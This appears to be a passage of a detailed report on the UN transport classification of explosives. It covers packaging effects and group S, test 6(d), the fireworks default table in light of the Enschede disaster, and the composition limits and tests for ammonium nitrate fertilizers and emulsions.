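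The largest gap in these tests is probably confinement during a fire. Tests 6(a) and 6(b) use heavy confinement but no external fire, while the bonfire test heats the packages in the open air. None of the three combines a prolonged fire with the steel walls of a container, or with hundreds of packages heating one another. The laboratory also normally runs the bonfire test only once.

A larger load may also burn differently. Suppose three 20 kg packages burn one after another in the bonfire, each for 25 seconds. The Manual treats these as separate events, and each lasts longer than the Division 1.3 limit of 21.7 seconds for 20 kg, so the burning time points to Division 1.4. If all three had burned together in 25 seconds, the limit for 60 kg would have applied, which is about 30 seconds, and the same product would have met the Division 1.3 criterion. In a full store, where heat builds up, more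 packages could burn at once than in the test.

Even a correctly assigned division does not indicate how much heat to expect. The burning-time limit rises with the cube root of the mass, so the heat at a fixed distance rises with the mass to the power of two thirds. At the threshold of Division 1.3, 100 kg produces 4 kW/m² at 15 m, while 500 kg produces 11.7 kW/m². Anyone planning an explosives store therefore has to account for the quantity separately.

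The United Nations warns that explosive divisions often apply only to a defined quantity and packaging, and that using them outside transport may require further thought. It also lets classifiers consider accident data, since an accident, such as an explosion at a fireworks store, may provide the only full-scale evidence. However, the rule does not require classifiers to use these data or specify how to weigh an accident against a laboratory result.

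## How packaging changes an explosive's classification

The same kind of detonator can have three different classifications, depending on how the specific detonator behaves in its package. For programmable electronic detonators, the Institute of Makers of Explosives, an American trade association, lists UN 0511 (1.1B), UN 0512 (1.4B) and UN 0513 (1.4S). All three entries have the same name and packing instruction.

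Packaging affects classification because it can determine whether one article sets off the next. If one detonator in a tight bundle goes off, the rest may follow at once, which would put the box in Division 1.1. In a partitioned tray, the same detonators may go off one at a time, which points to Division 1.4. If the packaging also confines the fragments and flame, the box may qualify for group S. A shaped charge directs much of its force one way, so the result also depends partly on which way it faces in the box.

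A stronger container can increase the hazard. Gun propellant that burns in a fibreboard box may explode in a closed steel drum, because the drum holds in the pressure until it bursts.

The Manual warns that "a relatively minor change" to the packaging can turn a lesser hazard into a mass explosion hazard. The United Nations therefore counts a new package design as a new product, even if the explosive inside stays the same. A new type of inner packaging or a new arrangement of the articles is enough to make it a new product.

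Packaging can make a forbidden explosive transportable. A substance that is too sensitive to impact, friction or flame fails test series 3, and nobody may ship it in that form. The manufacturer may, however, encapsulate or package it and submit the result to a drop test, which for packages is a fall of 12 m. If a substance fails the heat stability test at 75°C, the manufacturer has to alter the substance itself instead, presumably because packaging would not keep it from heating up on a hot journey.

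### What group S certifies

Most compatibility groups depend on what an explosive contains and how it is built. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), an article goes into group B if it contains a primary explosive and has fewer than two effective protective features. Group S instead depends on whether the package would confine the effects of an accident, so assigning it normally requires test data.

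Shippers gain a lot from this classification. Group S goods may travel with explosives of every other group except A and L. They may also fly with passengers, as ICAO's entries for electric detonators show:

| Entry | Classification | Limit per package, passenger aircraft | Limit per package, cargo aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN 0030 | 1.1B | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| UN 0255 | 1.4B | Forbidden | 75 kg |
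| UN 0456 | 1.4S | 25 kg | 100 kg |

A manufacturer of mining detonators can therefore ship them on scheduled passenger flights if its packaging is good enough. Some goods also need less paperwork. A PHMSA rule that took effect on 2 July 2026 lets American manufacturers classify tracer ammunition themselves. The resulting class is 1.4S, according to SGS's *New transportation rules for efficient classification and approvals of explosive materials* (2026), a notice from a testing and training company.

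Group S covers only accidents, but a thief can take a detonator out of its box. The Institute of Makers of Explosives records that the UN put both 1.4S and 1.4B electronic detonators on its list of goods that need extra security.

### Shaped charges and test 6(d)

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Experts on Its Twenty-Seventh Session* (1987) has an agenda item on finding a better method to classify 1.4S goods and distinguish them from 1.4C, the group for propellants and articles containing them.

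Canada pushed for test 6(d) in a paper published by the United Nations (2006). It was particularly concerned about the shaped charges that oil and gas companies use to perforate wells. Several of these charges were classified as 1.4S. When testers set off one charge in a package, the package often broke apart violently and the witness screens had holes in them.

Two existing tests, test 6(a) and the bonfire test, do not show what an intact package does in the open when one article inside goes off. In test 6(a), the sand or earth around the package hides what would otherwise fly out. In the bonfire test, the fire damages the packaging before the contents react.

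Canada proposed repeating test 6(a) without the confinement. The next version of the proposal (United Nations, 2007) rewrote the introduction to series 6 to cover four types of test instead of three. A third paper, the United Nations' *Explosives and related matters* (2008), added more example results. The new test entered the Manual with the fifth revised edition in 2009.

In test 6(d), the laboratory stands one package on a steel plate with nothing around it and sets off an article inside. The package fails if any of these things happens:

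- The plate has a dent or a hole.
- A flash or flame could ignite a sheet of ordinary paper 25 cm from the package.
- The package breaks open and throws out explosive contents.
- A fragment passes right through the packaging. A fragment that sticks in the wall does not count.

A shaped charge that fails cannot travel as UN 0441 (1.4S). If its other results support Division 1.4, it goes under UN 0440 (1.4D).

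Special provision 347 makes the test compulsory for selected 1.4S entries. A shipper may use one of these entries only if test 6(d) has shown that the hazardous effects stay inside the package. The provision covers:

- shaped charges (UN 0441), other commercial charges (UN 0445) and plastics-bonded bursting charges (UN 0460);
- detonators for ammunition (UN 0366), and non-electric, electric and electronic detonators for blasting (UN 0455, 0456 and 0513), as well as non-electric detonator assemblies (UN 0500);
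- cartridges that power mechanical devices (UN 0323).

Later editions extended the 6(d) test to some other entries, so a shipper should check the current list. The extra test can save work, because a laboratory may run it first and, if the package passes, skip 6(a) and 6(b). The laboratory still needs evidence of how the package behaves in a fire.

Authorities still disagree about how to classify oil-well equipment. In 2025, Austria proposed classification criteria for jet perforating guns, the assemblies that hold shaped charges in a well. IHMM reports that many authorities opposed the proposals because they expected the existing tests to decide whether a gun belongs in 1.4D. They accepted, however, that local approaches could be appropriate where there were extra measures to reduce the risk.

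The United Nations (2014) amended the Manual so that classifiers may assign small-arms cartridges (UN 0012) to group S using a separate projection test, in which no projection may exceed 8 joules. A 5 g fragment has that much energy at about 57 m/s. A detonator, by contrast, fails test 6(d) if any fragment gets through the packaging, regardless of its energy.

### How an article leaves Class 1

Some devices contain so little explosive that Class 1 would be excessive. A small pyrotechnic actuator that pushes a pin or closes a valve may do nothing noticeable outside its own casing. Paragraph 2.1.3.6.4 of the Model Regulations lets such an article leave Class 1 if three of them, tested individually and without packaging, meet all of these limits:

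- No outside surface gets hotter than 65°C, although a momentary spike to 200°C is acceptable.
- The casing does not rupture or fragment, and neither the article nor any detached part moves more than 1 m.
- The peak noise at 1 m does not exceed 135 decibels, on the C-weighted scale for loud sounds.
- No flash or flame could ignite a sheet of ordinary paper touching the article.
- Smoke, fumes or dust reduce visibility in a chamber of one cubic metre by no more than 50%.

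If an external fire could weaken the casing, the laboratory must also check the limits on heat and movement in a fire test. It may skip the smoke measurement if the other trials produce almost no smoke.

These limits are much stricter than the criteria for group S, which allow an article to burst or become very hot as long as the package contains the effects. Effective packaging can therefore put an article in group S but cannot take it out of Class 1. Packaging can still count against the article, because an authority may ask for tests of the packaged article if it thinks the package increases the danger.

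An article that leaves Class 1 may still belong in another class because of a different hazard. Articles that narrowly fail to meet the limits for leaving Class 1 currently remain in it. Americase reports that experts have discussed whether a proposed Class 9 division for low-hazard energetic articles should include some of them.

### After someone opens the box

Workers at a mine or factory eventually have to take detonators out of their packaging. Detonators that could only go off one at a time in their tray may set each other off when piled on a bench.

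The Manual now uses "as offered for classification" where older editions used "as packaged for transport". The United Nations explains that the two phrases mean the same thing for shipping. For supply and use, the newer phrase means the condition relevant to that application, so the classifier may have to consider a different quantity or container.

The GHS used to take its explosive categories straight from the transport divisions. A product could therefore keep a mild label in a workshop even if the mildness came from a shipping box that someone had thrown away. The ninth revised edition, published in 2021, replaced those categories with these:

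| Category | Explosives covered | Symbol and signal word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those without a division, and most of those removed from the primary packaging in which they received one | Exploding bomb, "Danger" |
| 2A | Those in Divisions 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 or 1.6, and any in Division 1.4 that do not qualify for 2B or 2C | Exploding bomb, "Danger" |
| 2B | Those in Division 1.4, outside group S, that meet additional conditions | Exploding bomb, "Warning" |
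| 2C | Those in Division 1.4, group S, that meet additional conditions | Exclamation mark, "Warning" |

Primary packaging is the minimum packaging in which the explosive should stay until use. Taking an inner box out of its shipping carton therefore does not by itself put the contents in Category 1, but emptying the inner box usually does. Articles are an exception if they received their division without primary packaging, or in primary packaging that does not reduce the explosion.

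The additional conditions for 2B and 2C exclude articles that detonate and break apart when they work as intended. They also exclude products that cause a high-hazard event in the package tests, such as a hole in the steel plate, and products that need more than their primary packaging to prevent such an event.

Electric detonators can be classified very differently under transport rules and the GHS. In suitable packaging, they are 1.4S for transport and may be carried on passenger aircraft. Because they detonate and break apart in normal use, they cannot be in 2C, so the GHS puts them in 2A with Division 1.1 explosives. Once removed from their primary packaging, they will usually be in Category 1. Both systems' results make sense because the airline carries a closed box, while the blaster handles the detonators themselves.

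### Industry's review of the 1.4S criteria

SAAMI, which represents American manufacturers of sporting firearms and ammunition, wants to revisit the criteria for 1.4S. Its 2025 paper covered only small-arms cartridges. According to IHMM, the UN's working group on energetic materials supported research into how fragment impacts injure people, including work on possible changes to the projection test for cartridges.

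There is a good case for that research, because energy is only a rough guide to injury. A sharp sliver of metal with 8 joules can do more damage than a blunt cartridge case with the same energy. A limit based on injury could be looser or stricter than the present one, depending on the fragment, and SAAMI's members would benefit from a looser one.

National authorities worried about creating a double standard within 1.4S, and several wanted any new approach to apply to all 1.4S goods. The criteria are already not fully uniform, because cartridges have their own projection test. The authorities' concern is still reasonable, because a firefighter who sees "1.4S" on a box should not have to know which industry packed it.

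The working group also discussed whether the GHS criteria for 2C could clarify what counts as a hazardous effect in test 6(d). Some members supported the idea, but others objected that the GHS lacks tests that measure how severe an event is. Borrowing its wording might therefore replace one loosely defined term with another.

By July 2026 SAAMI had widened its review from cartridges to 1.4S explosives in general. It asked the Sub-Committee for views on the proposed work and its principles, and will return with a new proposal and supporting data in 2027, according to *Rapport från det 68:e mötet med FN:s subkommitté TDG* (2026), the report on the Sub-Committee's 68th session by Sweden's civil defence agency, Myndigheten för civilt försvar.

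### Should risk-reducing features count?

COSTHA, an industry association for the transport of hazardous articles, raised a different question about the exclusion limits. Some articles have features that reduce the effects if the article goes off. For example, a small gas generator might pass with a removable metal guard but throw a part 3 m without it. The rules do not specify whether the laboratory should test it with the guard on.

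The argument for testing with the guard on is that the Model Regulations concern transport. If the guard stays on throughout the journey, a test without it measures a hazard that carriers and emergency crews are unlikely to meet.

The argument for removing it concerns what happens after transport. IHMM's account of the 2025 discussion notes that some countries also use the Model Regulations for security and the safe storage of explosives. In those countries, an article excluded from Class 1 may escape explosives controls altogether, even if its owner later takes off the guard. The GHS deals with a similar problem by reclassifying explosives when they leave their packaging, but exclusion from Class 1 has no equivalent step.

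The authorities disagreed on whether to remove such features for the test, but agreed that it would be valuable to list them in the approval document. Listing them seems worthwhile either way, because warehouse staff or a second authority could then see which features the exclusion depends on. A stricter option would be to count only features that nobody can remove without destroying the article.

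COSTHA brought the question back in July 2026, and the Sub-Committee again found that it needed more work. A revised proposal is due in 2027. Changes from the July 2026 session would enter the European road and rail rules in 2029, according to *Samråd inför FN:s subkommittémöte (berör ADR/RID 2029)* (2026), a consultation held before the meeting by the Swedish agency Myndigheten för civilt försvar. Since COSTHA and SAAMI will both return in the next two-year cycle, any change they secure will probably not take effect in those rules until 2031.

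## Classifying fireworks from a table instead of by test

On 13 May 2000, a fireworks warehouse blew up in a residential district of Enschede, the Netherlands. Nearly every firework inside had a 1.4 label, and most of those labels were wrong. Series 6 tests could have revealed the error, but fireworks come in many types and test ranges are scarce. The UN later adopted a table that gives the division of each common type without a test.

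### The stock at Enschede

The licence allowed the company, SE Fireworks, to store 158.5 tonnes of Division 1.4 fireworks, or 136.5 tonnes of Division 1.4 and 2 tonnes of Division 1.3. Commissie onderzoek vuurwerkramp's *De vuurwerkramp* (2001), the report of the official inquiry (the Oosting commission), estimated the true divisions from tests by TNO, a Dutch research organisation. TNO had tested fireworks that SE Fireworks had sold to other companies and a delivery that was on its way to the warehouse that day.

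| Division | Licensed (tonnes) | Estimated stock (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 153.7 |
| 1.4 | 136.5 | 16.3 |

The warehouse therefore held about 77 times as much Division 1.3 material as the licence allowed.

China supplied 90–95% of Dutch firework imports, and the producers there usually labelled them 1.4S or 1.4G. A more severe class made freight more expensive, and it was unclear whether the producers had based their labels on proper tests. Dutch authorities did not check the class of professional fireworks at the border, although Britain, Germany and the United States did.

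The fire began in a workshop, and its cause remains unknown. It led to three explosions of increasing violence, which Weerheijm, van Wees and colleagues (2002) describe in *The fireworks disaster in Enschede Part 2*. A steel container exploded at about 15:34. Some 40 seconds later, a row of seven prefabricated concrete garages exploded with the force of about 800 kg of TNT. About a minute after that, the main bunkers and the remaining containers exploded with the force of 4 to 5 tonnes of TNT.

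The commission counted 22 dead, including four firefighters, and about 950 injured. The later NL Times report *Government cover-up alleged in fireworks disaster that killed 23, injured 950* (2019) gives the death toll as 23. The explosions razed buildings within 250 m and caused about €500 million in damage, according to *Explosion of a fireworks warehouse* (2009) from BARPI, the French industrial accident bureau.

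TNO's tests also showed that Division 1.3 fireworks can mass-explode if Division 1.1 fireworks are among them. The Oosting commission estimated that more than 40 tonnes of the stock could have reacted this way because the company had stored different divisions together. Experts from Britain, Germany and the United States reviewed the reconstruction and agreed with the Dutch investigators that correctly classified 1.4 fireworks alone could not have caused a disaster of this size.

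Besides the problem with the labels, the company had two more containers than its licence allowed, and kept about 900 kg of fireworks in a workshop that should have been empty outside working hours. The commission thought the owners should have doubted the labels, because they fired the same products at their own shows and could see how violent they were. The government had also failed to act on what a 1991 fireworks explosion at Culemborg had revealed about classification.

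The commission recommended that a central body test each type of professional firework, and that the authorities treat untested types as Division 1.1. That would remove any benefit from skipping the tests, but it would also put a harmless fountain in the same division as a large shell until a laboratory had tested the fountain.

### The CHAF project

The European Union funded a project called CHAF to study the hazards of transporting and storing fireworks in bulk. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the study was prompted by concern that the UN tests might not suit fireworks because they were developed for high explosives and munitions, yet storage sites had no other indicator of the hazard. TNO worked on the project with BAM, a German materials institute, and HSL, the British safety regulator's laboratory.

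The researchers planned to run the standard UN tests first, with extra instruments to measure temperature, pressure and radiation. For these tests, von Oertzen, Myatt and de Jong looked for fireworks close to the boundaries between divisions, where a classification is most likely to be wrong (*CHAF Workpackage 6 Report*). The researchers would then set fire to steel containers and concrete structures full of packaged display fireworks, and compare the results with those of new, smaller tests designed to reproduce the confinement of a store.

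CHAF found that fountains and rockets, which mainly produce intense heat, may go from burning to a mass explosion when packed densely in storage. A test on a few boxes in the open could miss this, and so could a table based on the properties of a single firework.

### How to read the default table

The default table entered the Model Regulations in 2005. To use it, the classifier finds the type of firework, checks that the product fits the definition, and then compares its size and contents with the specifications. These are three of the types:

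| Type and definition | Specification | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Shell: a device with a delay fuse and bursting charge, fired from a mortar | Any report shell (one made to produce a bang) | 1.1G |
| | Colour shell, 180 mm or more | 1.1G |
| | Colour shell under 180 mm, more than 25% flash composition | 1.1G |
| | Colour shell under 180 mm, 25% flash composition or less | 1.3G |
| | Colour shell of up to 50 mm, or with up to 60 g of pyrotechnic substance, and no more than 2% flash composition | 1.4G |
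| Roman candle: a tube that fires a series of pyrotechnic units | 50 mm or more with any flash composition, or under 50 mm with more than 25% | 1.1G |
| | 50 mm or more, no flash composition | 1.2G |
| | Under 50 mm, 25% flash composition or less | 1.3G |
| | Up to 30 mm, units of up to 25 g each, 5% flash composition or less | 1.4G |
| Fountain: a non-metallic case of pressed composition that gives off sparks and flame | 1 kg of pyrotechnic substance or more | 1.3G |
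| | Less than 1 kg | 1.4G |

If a product meets the specifications for more than one division, the narrower specification, which describes the milder product, applies. A 40 mm colour shell with 1% flash composition (the fast-burning material that makes bangs and bursts shells open) is therefore 1.4G, although it also meets the broader specification for shells under 180 mm.

A Roman candle with 20 g units and 4% flash composition is 1.4G if its tube has an inside diameter of 30 mm, but 1.3G if the diameter is 32 mm. At 50 mm it would be 1.1G, because at that size any amount of flash composition is enough for that classification.

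The share of flash composition can also decide the result. Suppose a 100 mm colour shell contains 300 g of pyrotechnic substance, and the lifting charge that propels it out of the mortar contains another 100 g. The percentages refer to all the pyrotechnic substance, so the total is 400 g. With 90 g of flash composition in the shell, the share is 22.5% and the shell is 1.3G. If the maker replaces 20 g of other material with flash composition, the share rises to 27.5% and the shell is 1.1G. A classifier who forgot the lifting charge would calculate 30% for the first shell and wrongly classify it as 1.1G.

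The limits are partly conventional. An earlier draft of the table set the limit for colour shells at 200 mm instead of 180 mm. According to BARPI, the Enschede investigators used UN default values that put shells of 12 inches (about 300 mm) or more in Division 1.1, although the Oosting commission itself cites TNO's tests.

The choice of limit makes a large difference to the Enschede figures. BARPI's inventory lists 7.6 tonnes of 8-inch and 10-inch shells (roughly 200 and 250 mm across) in two of the bunkers. The current table would put all of these in 1.1G, more than four times the 1.7 tonnes that the commission assigned to Division 1.1 for the whole site.

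### Testing for flash composition

In the table, a substance is presumed to be flash composition if it is used to make a noise, to burst or propel a firework, or to produce a "waterfall" (a curtain of falling sparks). A manufacturer can rebut this presumption with a negative result in either of the two tests in Appendix 7 of the Manual. The details below come from the seventh edition.

In the British test, the laboratory ignites 0.5 g of the substance in a closed steel vessel and records the pressure. The substance counts as flash composition if the pressure takes 6 milliseconds or less to rise from 690 to 2,070 kilopascals above atmospheric pressure. The laboratory fires three samples and uses the shortest time.

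The American test uses 25 g of the substance in a cardboard tube. The tube stands inside a heavy steel sleeve, on a steel plate 1 mm thick. The substance is flash composition if any trial tears or pierces the plate, or if the dents from three trials average more than 15 mm deep.

The two tests agree on eleven of the United Nations' twelve example substances. The exception, a substance used for loud reports, took 2.15 milliseconds in the British test, well inside the limit for flash composition. In the American test, its average dent was 11.3 mm, so it did not count as flash composition. Since one negative result is enough to rule out flash composition, a manufacturer of that substance could choose the American test and get a milder division for some fireworks.

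An ingredient list is not enough to apply the table, because physical form also matters. One bursting charge counted as flash composition as a powder but not when coated onto cottonseed cores, even though the chemical proportions were the same.

### When test results override the table

Britain applies the table to most imported fireworks. HSE's *UN default scheme for fireworks* explains that the scheme is for products without test results or satisfactory documents from the country of manufacture. The applicant sends technical drawings and composition data to show that the product matches an entry in the table. HSE must still agree to the classification, and it warns companies that the table does not allow them to classify their own products.

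Series 6 results take precedence over the table. A manufacturer who thinks that a 1.3G entry is too severe can pay for tests and may get 1.4G, but the results can also put the product in a more severe division. A firework with no entry in the table can be classified only by testing.

As an exception, a waterfall that contains flash composition is classified as 1.1G whatever its series 6 results. Manufacturers can rely on the table only if they pack their fireworks in fibreboard boxes.

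France relies more on testing. BARPI reports that all fireworks imported into France must be reclassified based on tests. The national institute INERIS has also drawn up its own default table from many earlier test results, so the French defaults do not always match the UN's. For example, the French scheme does not use Division 1.2 as a default for fireworks.

### Cheap to use, easy to deceive

The table's main advantage is that using it costs less than testing. A small importer may sell hundreds of different products, and a full set of series 6 tests for each would use up a lot of stock and time on a test range. The table also gives the same classification in every country that applies it, provided that the classifiers have the same data.

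However, the classifier usually gets those data from the company that benefits from a lower hazard classification. Suppose a manufacturer declares 24% flash composition in a shell that contains 30%. The drawings will look correct and the table will give 1.3G, although the shell should be 1.1G. The table makes it possible to classify fireworks without tests, but it does not fix another problem at Enschede, which was that nobody checked the labels.

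The table makes checking easier because an inspector can measure a tube with a ruler, weigh the contents and send a few grams to a laboratory for the British flash composition test, instead of burning a stack of boxes. The Oosting commission recommended a similar approach for imports, in which inspectors would check documents and labels and test random samples. If nobody tests samples, a default classification is reliable only if the manufacturer's paperwork is accurate.

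Manufacturers have a reason to challenge a table entry that is too severe but little reason to challenge one that is too mild, so over time voluntary testing will probably correct more of the entries that are too severe. Regulators would have to fund their own tests to find the entries that are too mild, which are the more dangerous errors.

The United States sets its own limits to separate consumer fireworks from display fireworks. NFPA, the fire-safety standards body, puts shells with more than 60 g of composition and firecrackers with more than 130 mg of salute powder in the 1.3G display group. PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials Streamlining Requirements for the Approval of Certain Energetic Materials* (2026) introduced exceptions for the mildest products, ground devices and novelties. Under PHMSA's *Exceptions for Division 1.3 and 1.4 fireworks*, manufacturers may themselves classify listed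 ground devices as UN 0336 if the devices meet set conditions.

PHMSA is stricter about professional fireworks. Its *Hazardous Materials Allowing Fireworks Certification Agencies (FCAs) to Approve Professional Fireworks* bars private certifiers from approving articles for professional use as 1.4G under an industry standard. The difference seems sensible, since a wrong label on a small fountain does much less harm than one on a case of display shells.

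### Fireworks in storage

Even a 1.4 label assigned in good faith may poorly predict how fireworks behave in a warehouse fire. According to BARPI, after the 1991 Culemborg explosion, Dutch authorities recommended separate classification procedures for manufacture, assembly and storage, instead of simply applying the transport result to them.

More than two decades after Enschede, the Dutch parliament commissioned a study of the lessons from both disasters. According to the University of Twente's *UT report 'Lessons from two fireworks disasters' presented*, consumer fireworks with a low hazard classification can also mass-explode in a storage fire, which affects the instructions firefighters need.

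NFPA, by contrast, does not require a magazine for consumer fireworks, because it considers that each one contains too little composition for them to pose a mass explosion hazard in storage. But the amount in each firework does not alone determine how thousands of them behave together. The Twente finding fits better with CHAF's evidence on dense storage and is the safer basis for deciding how close a fire crew should go. It does not contradict the Enschede experts, who concluded that 1.4 fireworks could not cause a disaster of that size but did not rule out every mass explosion.

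A label becomes even less informative once someone takes the fireworks apart. On 8 April 2011, an explosion at a storage site in Waipahu, Hawaii, killed five workers whose company was disposing of fireworks. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the accident in *Donaldson Enterprises, Inc. Fireworks Disposal Explosion and Fire* (2013). The workers had been cutting open one-inch firework tubes and separating the shells from the black powder. ISHN's *Unsafe practices led to Honolulu fireworks blast that killed five workers* reports the board's calculation that collecting these materials in boxes increased the explosion hazard more than 450 times. The board found no federal, state or local safety requirements or industry standards for fireworks disposal.

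## Where ammonium nitrate falls and the disasters the classes did not prevent

Ammonium nitrate is a white salt that farmers spread for its nitrogen and mining companies use in blasting. It feeds oxygen to a fire, and under some conditions it can decompose or explode. Fertilizer makers, like fireworks makers, sell too many products to test each one, so the UN rules classify solid ammonium nitrate products mainly by their ingredients. Depending on what else it contains, a product can be an explosive, an oxidizer, a Class 9 fertilizer or outside the rules.

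| Product | UN number | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate with more than 0.2% combustible material | UN 0222 | 1.1D |
| Ammonium nitrate with 0.2% or less that gives a positive result in test series 2 | UN 0222 | 1.1D |
| Other ammonium nitrate with 0.2% or less | UN 1942 | Division 5.1 |
| Fertilizers rich in ammonium nitrate | UN 2067 | Division 5.1 |
| Some weaker fertilizers, if decomposition spreads through them | UN 2071 | Class 9 |
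| Emulsions for making blasting explosives, if they pass test series 8 | UN 3375 | Division 5.1 |
| Other fertilizers below the limits | none | unregulated |

Ammonium nitrate that meets the criterion in either of the first two rows falls under UN 0222. The UN reworded the rule in 2018 to make this clear, as Boston, the explosives makers' consultant on UN matters, explains in *UN Decisions and the Explosives Industry*. In 2000 the Sub-Committee decided to delete five other ammonium nitrate entries after a joint paper from Canada, the United States and the European fertilizer manufacturers, according to the United Nations' *Proposals for amending ammonium nitrate entries* (2000).

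### The composition limits

Section 39 of the Manual contains the rules for solid fertilizers. The limits below come from the seventh edition. A compound fertilizer has at least two of the three main nutrients (nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium), while a straight nitrogen fertilizer has only nitrogen.

| Fertilizer | Ammonium nitrate | Other conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 90% or more | No more than 0.2% combustible material and 5% ammonium sulphate | UN 2067 |
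| Any | 90% or more | More than 0.2% combustible material | Class 1 |
| Compound | Over 70%, under 90% | No more than 0.4% combustible material | UN 2067 |
| Compound | 70% or less | No more than 0.4% combustible material, or any amount if the nitrate is 45% or less | Trough test decides between UN 2071 and no class |
| Straight nitrogen, diluted with limestone, dolomite or mineral calcium sulphate | Over 80%, under 90% | No more than 0.4% combustible material | UN 2067 |
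| The same | Over 70%, up to 80% | The same | No class |
| Straight nitrogen, with other inorganic material | Over 70%, under 90% | The same | UN 2067 |
| Straight nitrogen, with ammonium sulphate | Over 45%, up to 70% | The same, and the two salts together exceed 70% | UN 2067 |

Combustible material includes organic matter, which the classifier counts as carbon, and other substances that can oxidize, such as sulphur. A compound fertilizer with over 70% nitrate and more than 5% ammonium sulphate must contain at least 10% of other inorganic material. A product that contains enough of an incompatible substance to make the nitrate less stable does not qualify as UN 2067. It may be shipped only under another suitable entry in Class 1 or Division 5.1, with the competent authority's approval.

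The ammonium nitrate content is calculated, since the ammonium and nitrate ions can come from different ingredients. *Guidance for UN Transport Classification of Ammonium Nitrate Based Substances* (2011), published by the manufacturers' association Fertilizers Europe, gives the example of a fertilizer with 7% nitrogen as nitrate and 12% as ammonium. Only 7 of the 12 percentage points of ammonium nitrogen can be paired with nitrate, so the nitrogen counted as ammonium nitrate makes up 14% of the product. Pure ammonium nitrate is 35% nitrogen, so the ammonium nitrate content is 14/35, or 40%. By the same method, a blend of potassium nitrate and ammonium phosphate can count as 28% ammonium nitrate even though neither ingredient contains it.

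Tests have a limited role in section 39, and mostly they can only make the class more severe. A fertilizer must show no explosive properties in test series 2 to use UN 2067. But a good result in series 2 cannot take a fertilizer out of Class 1 if its composition puts it there, and a good result in the standard tests for oxidizing solids cannot take it out of Division 5.1. The United Nations bases these limits on the fertilizers' composition and on experience of how they behave. The limits are stricter than the fireworks table, which a manufacturer can usually override with test results.

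### Two bags of fertilizer

Suppose a company sells two fertilizers made only of ammonium nitrate and ground limestone, one with 27% nitrogen and the other with 28.5%. Dividing by 35%, the nitrogen content of pure ammonium nitrate, gives an ammonium nitrate content of 77.1% for the first and 81.4% for the second. The limit for nitrate diluted with limestone is 80%, which corresponds to 28% nitrogen, so the first product is unregulated and the second is an oxidizer, UN 2067.

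The filler also affects the classification. If the company replaced the limestone in the first bag with clay, the limit would drop from 80% to 70%, and the product would become UN 2067 even though the amount of nitrate stayed the same.

A small amount of potash can have the opposite effect. One Fertilizers Europe example contains 69% ammonium nitrate, 22% ammonium sulphate and 9% potassium chloride. The potassium makes it a compound fertilizer, and because decomposition does not spread through it in the trough test, it has no hazard class. With 31% ammonium sulphate and no potassium chloride, it would be a straight nitrogen fertilizer in which the two salts together exceed 70%, and it would be classified as UN 2067 regardless of the trough test result.

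The behaviour of the material does not change suddenly at these boundaries. The association describes the system as "broad and pragmatic" and says that it cannot cover every combination precisely. A composition rule is quick to apply, however, because a chemist can check nitrogen content in any ordinary laboratory.

### The trough test

Some compound fertilizers decompose slowly when part of the heap gets hot, and the reaction then spreads through the rest without further heating, giving off toxic gas. The UN 2071 classification addresses this hazard, which is separate from the danger of an explosion.

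For the trough test, the laboratory fills a wire-mesh trough 50 cm long with the fertilizer and heats one end until the decomposition has advanced 3 to 5 cm, which can take two hours for very stable products. The laboratory then turns off the heat and notes the position of the decomposition front about 20 minutes later. If the decomposition continues through the whole trough, the product is UN 2071. If it stops, the product is free of this hazard.

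Of the Manual's five example fertilizers, two decomposed along the full 50 cm and three stopped after 10 cm. The nutrient numbers on the bag do not predict the result. One of the two that failed had less than 1% chloride, but it contained traces of cobalt and copper.

UN 2071 applies only to sea and air transport, so no dangerous goods rules apply when a lorry carries the same fertilizer. In 2002, American rules had the same exemption for products that pass the trough test, according to a letter from PHMSA, but Fertilizers Europe notes that some transport codes apply UN 2071 even to products that pass. Ships and barges may not carry the fertilizer in bulk if decomposition advances through it faster than 25 cm an hour, or 6 m a day, in the test. Packaged fertilizer is exempt from that limit.

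### Emulsions and test series 8

Mining companies also buy ammonium nitrate as an emulsion of fine droplets of nitrate solution in oil. It becomes a blasting explosive only after further processing. Tankers carry it in loads of 20 tonnes or more. Canada reported in the United Nations' *Comments on proposals contained in document ST/SG/AC.10/2000/20* (2000) that some countries classed the emulsion in Division 1.1, some in 1.5 and some in 5.1, while others did not regulate it.

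Canada blamed the tests, which had been designed for small packages of traditional explosives, such as dynamite and TNT, at ordinary temperatures, while emulsions often travel in bulk at 70–80°C. A working group therefore replaced three existing tests it had planned to use with larger shock and heat tests. The Committee adopted the result as test series 8 in December 2002, along with the flow chart in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2003).

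An emulsion must pass three tests to enter Division 5.1:

1. In test 8(a), the laboratory keeps about 400 ml in an insulated vessel, usually at 20°C above the highest temperature expected in transport. If the sample becomes 6°C hotter than its surroundings within seven days, it is not stable enough to transport.
2. In test 8(b), the sample receives a strong shock through a plastic barrier. If it punches a clean hole in a steel plate in any of three trials, it becomes a candidate for Class 1.
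3. Test 8(c) is a version of the Koenen test, the heated-tube test that musk xylene failed, with a 2 mm vent hole. The emulsion needs three trials without an explosion, out of no more than five. An emulsion that fails becomes a candidate for Division 1.5.

Research by Orica, an explosives manufacturer, found that the third test produces false positives, failing some emulsions that should pass. Boston links these results to high water content and to oils that do not evaporate easily. Solids in the emulsion can also block the vent hole, causing a pressure buildup that reflects the equipment more than the product.

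In 2018, on a proposal from Canada and the Institute of Makers of Explosives, the UN added test 8(e), which measures an emulsion's minimum burning pressure. An emulsion usually needs some pressure to keep burning, and a higher minimum means a safer product. The laboratory ignites a series of samples, lowering the pressure after one burns completely and raising it after one goes out. After at least 12 trials, it calculates the minimum burning pressure as the midpoint between the highest pressure at which a sample went out and the lowest at which one burned. If the result is below 5.6 megapascals, about 55 times atmospheric pressure, the emulsion is not classified in Division 5.1.

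An emulsion gets this second chance only if it took more than 60 seconds to react in the Koenen test and contains more than 14% water. It must still pass the other two tests. Water content alone would be a poor substitute for the burning test, since in the Manual's examples an emulsion with 14.7% water failed at 4.17 megapascals, while one with 14.6% passed at 6.82.

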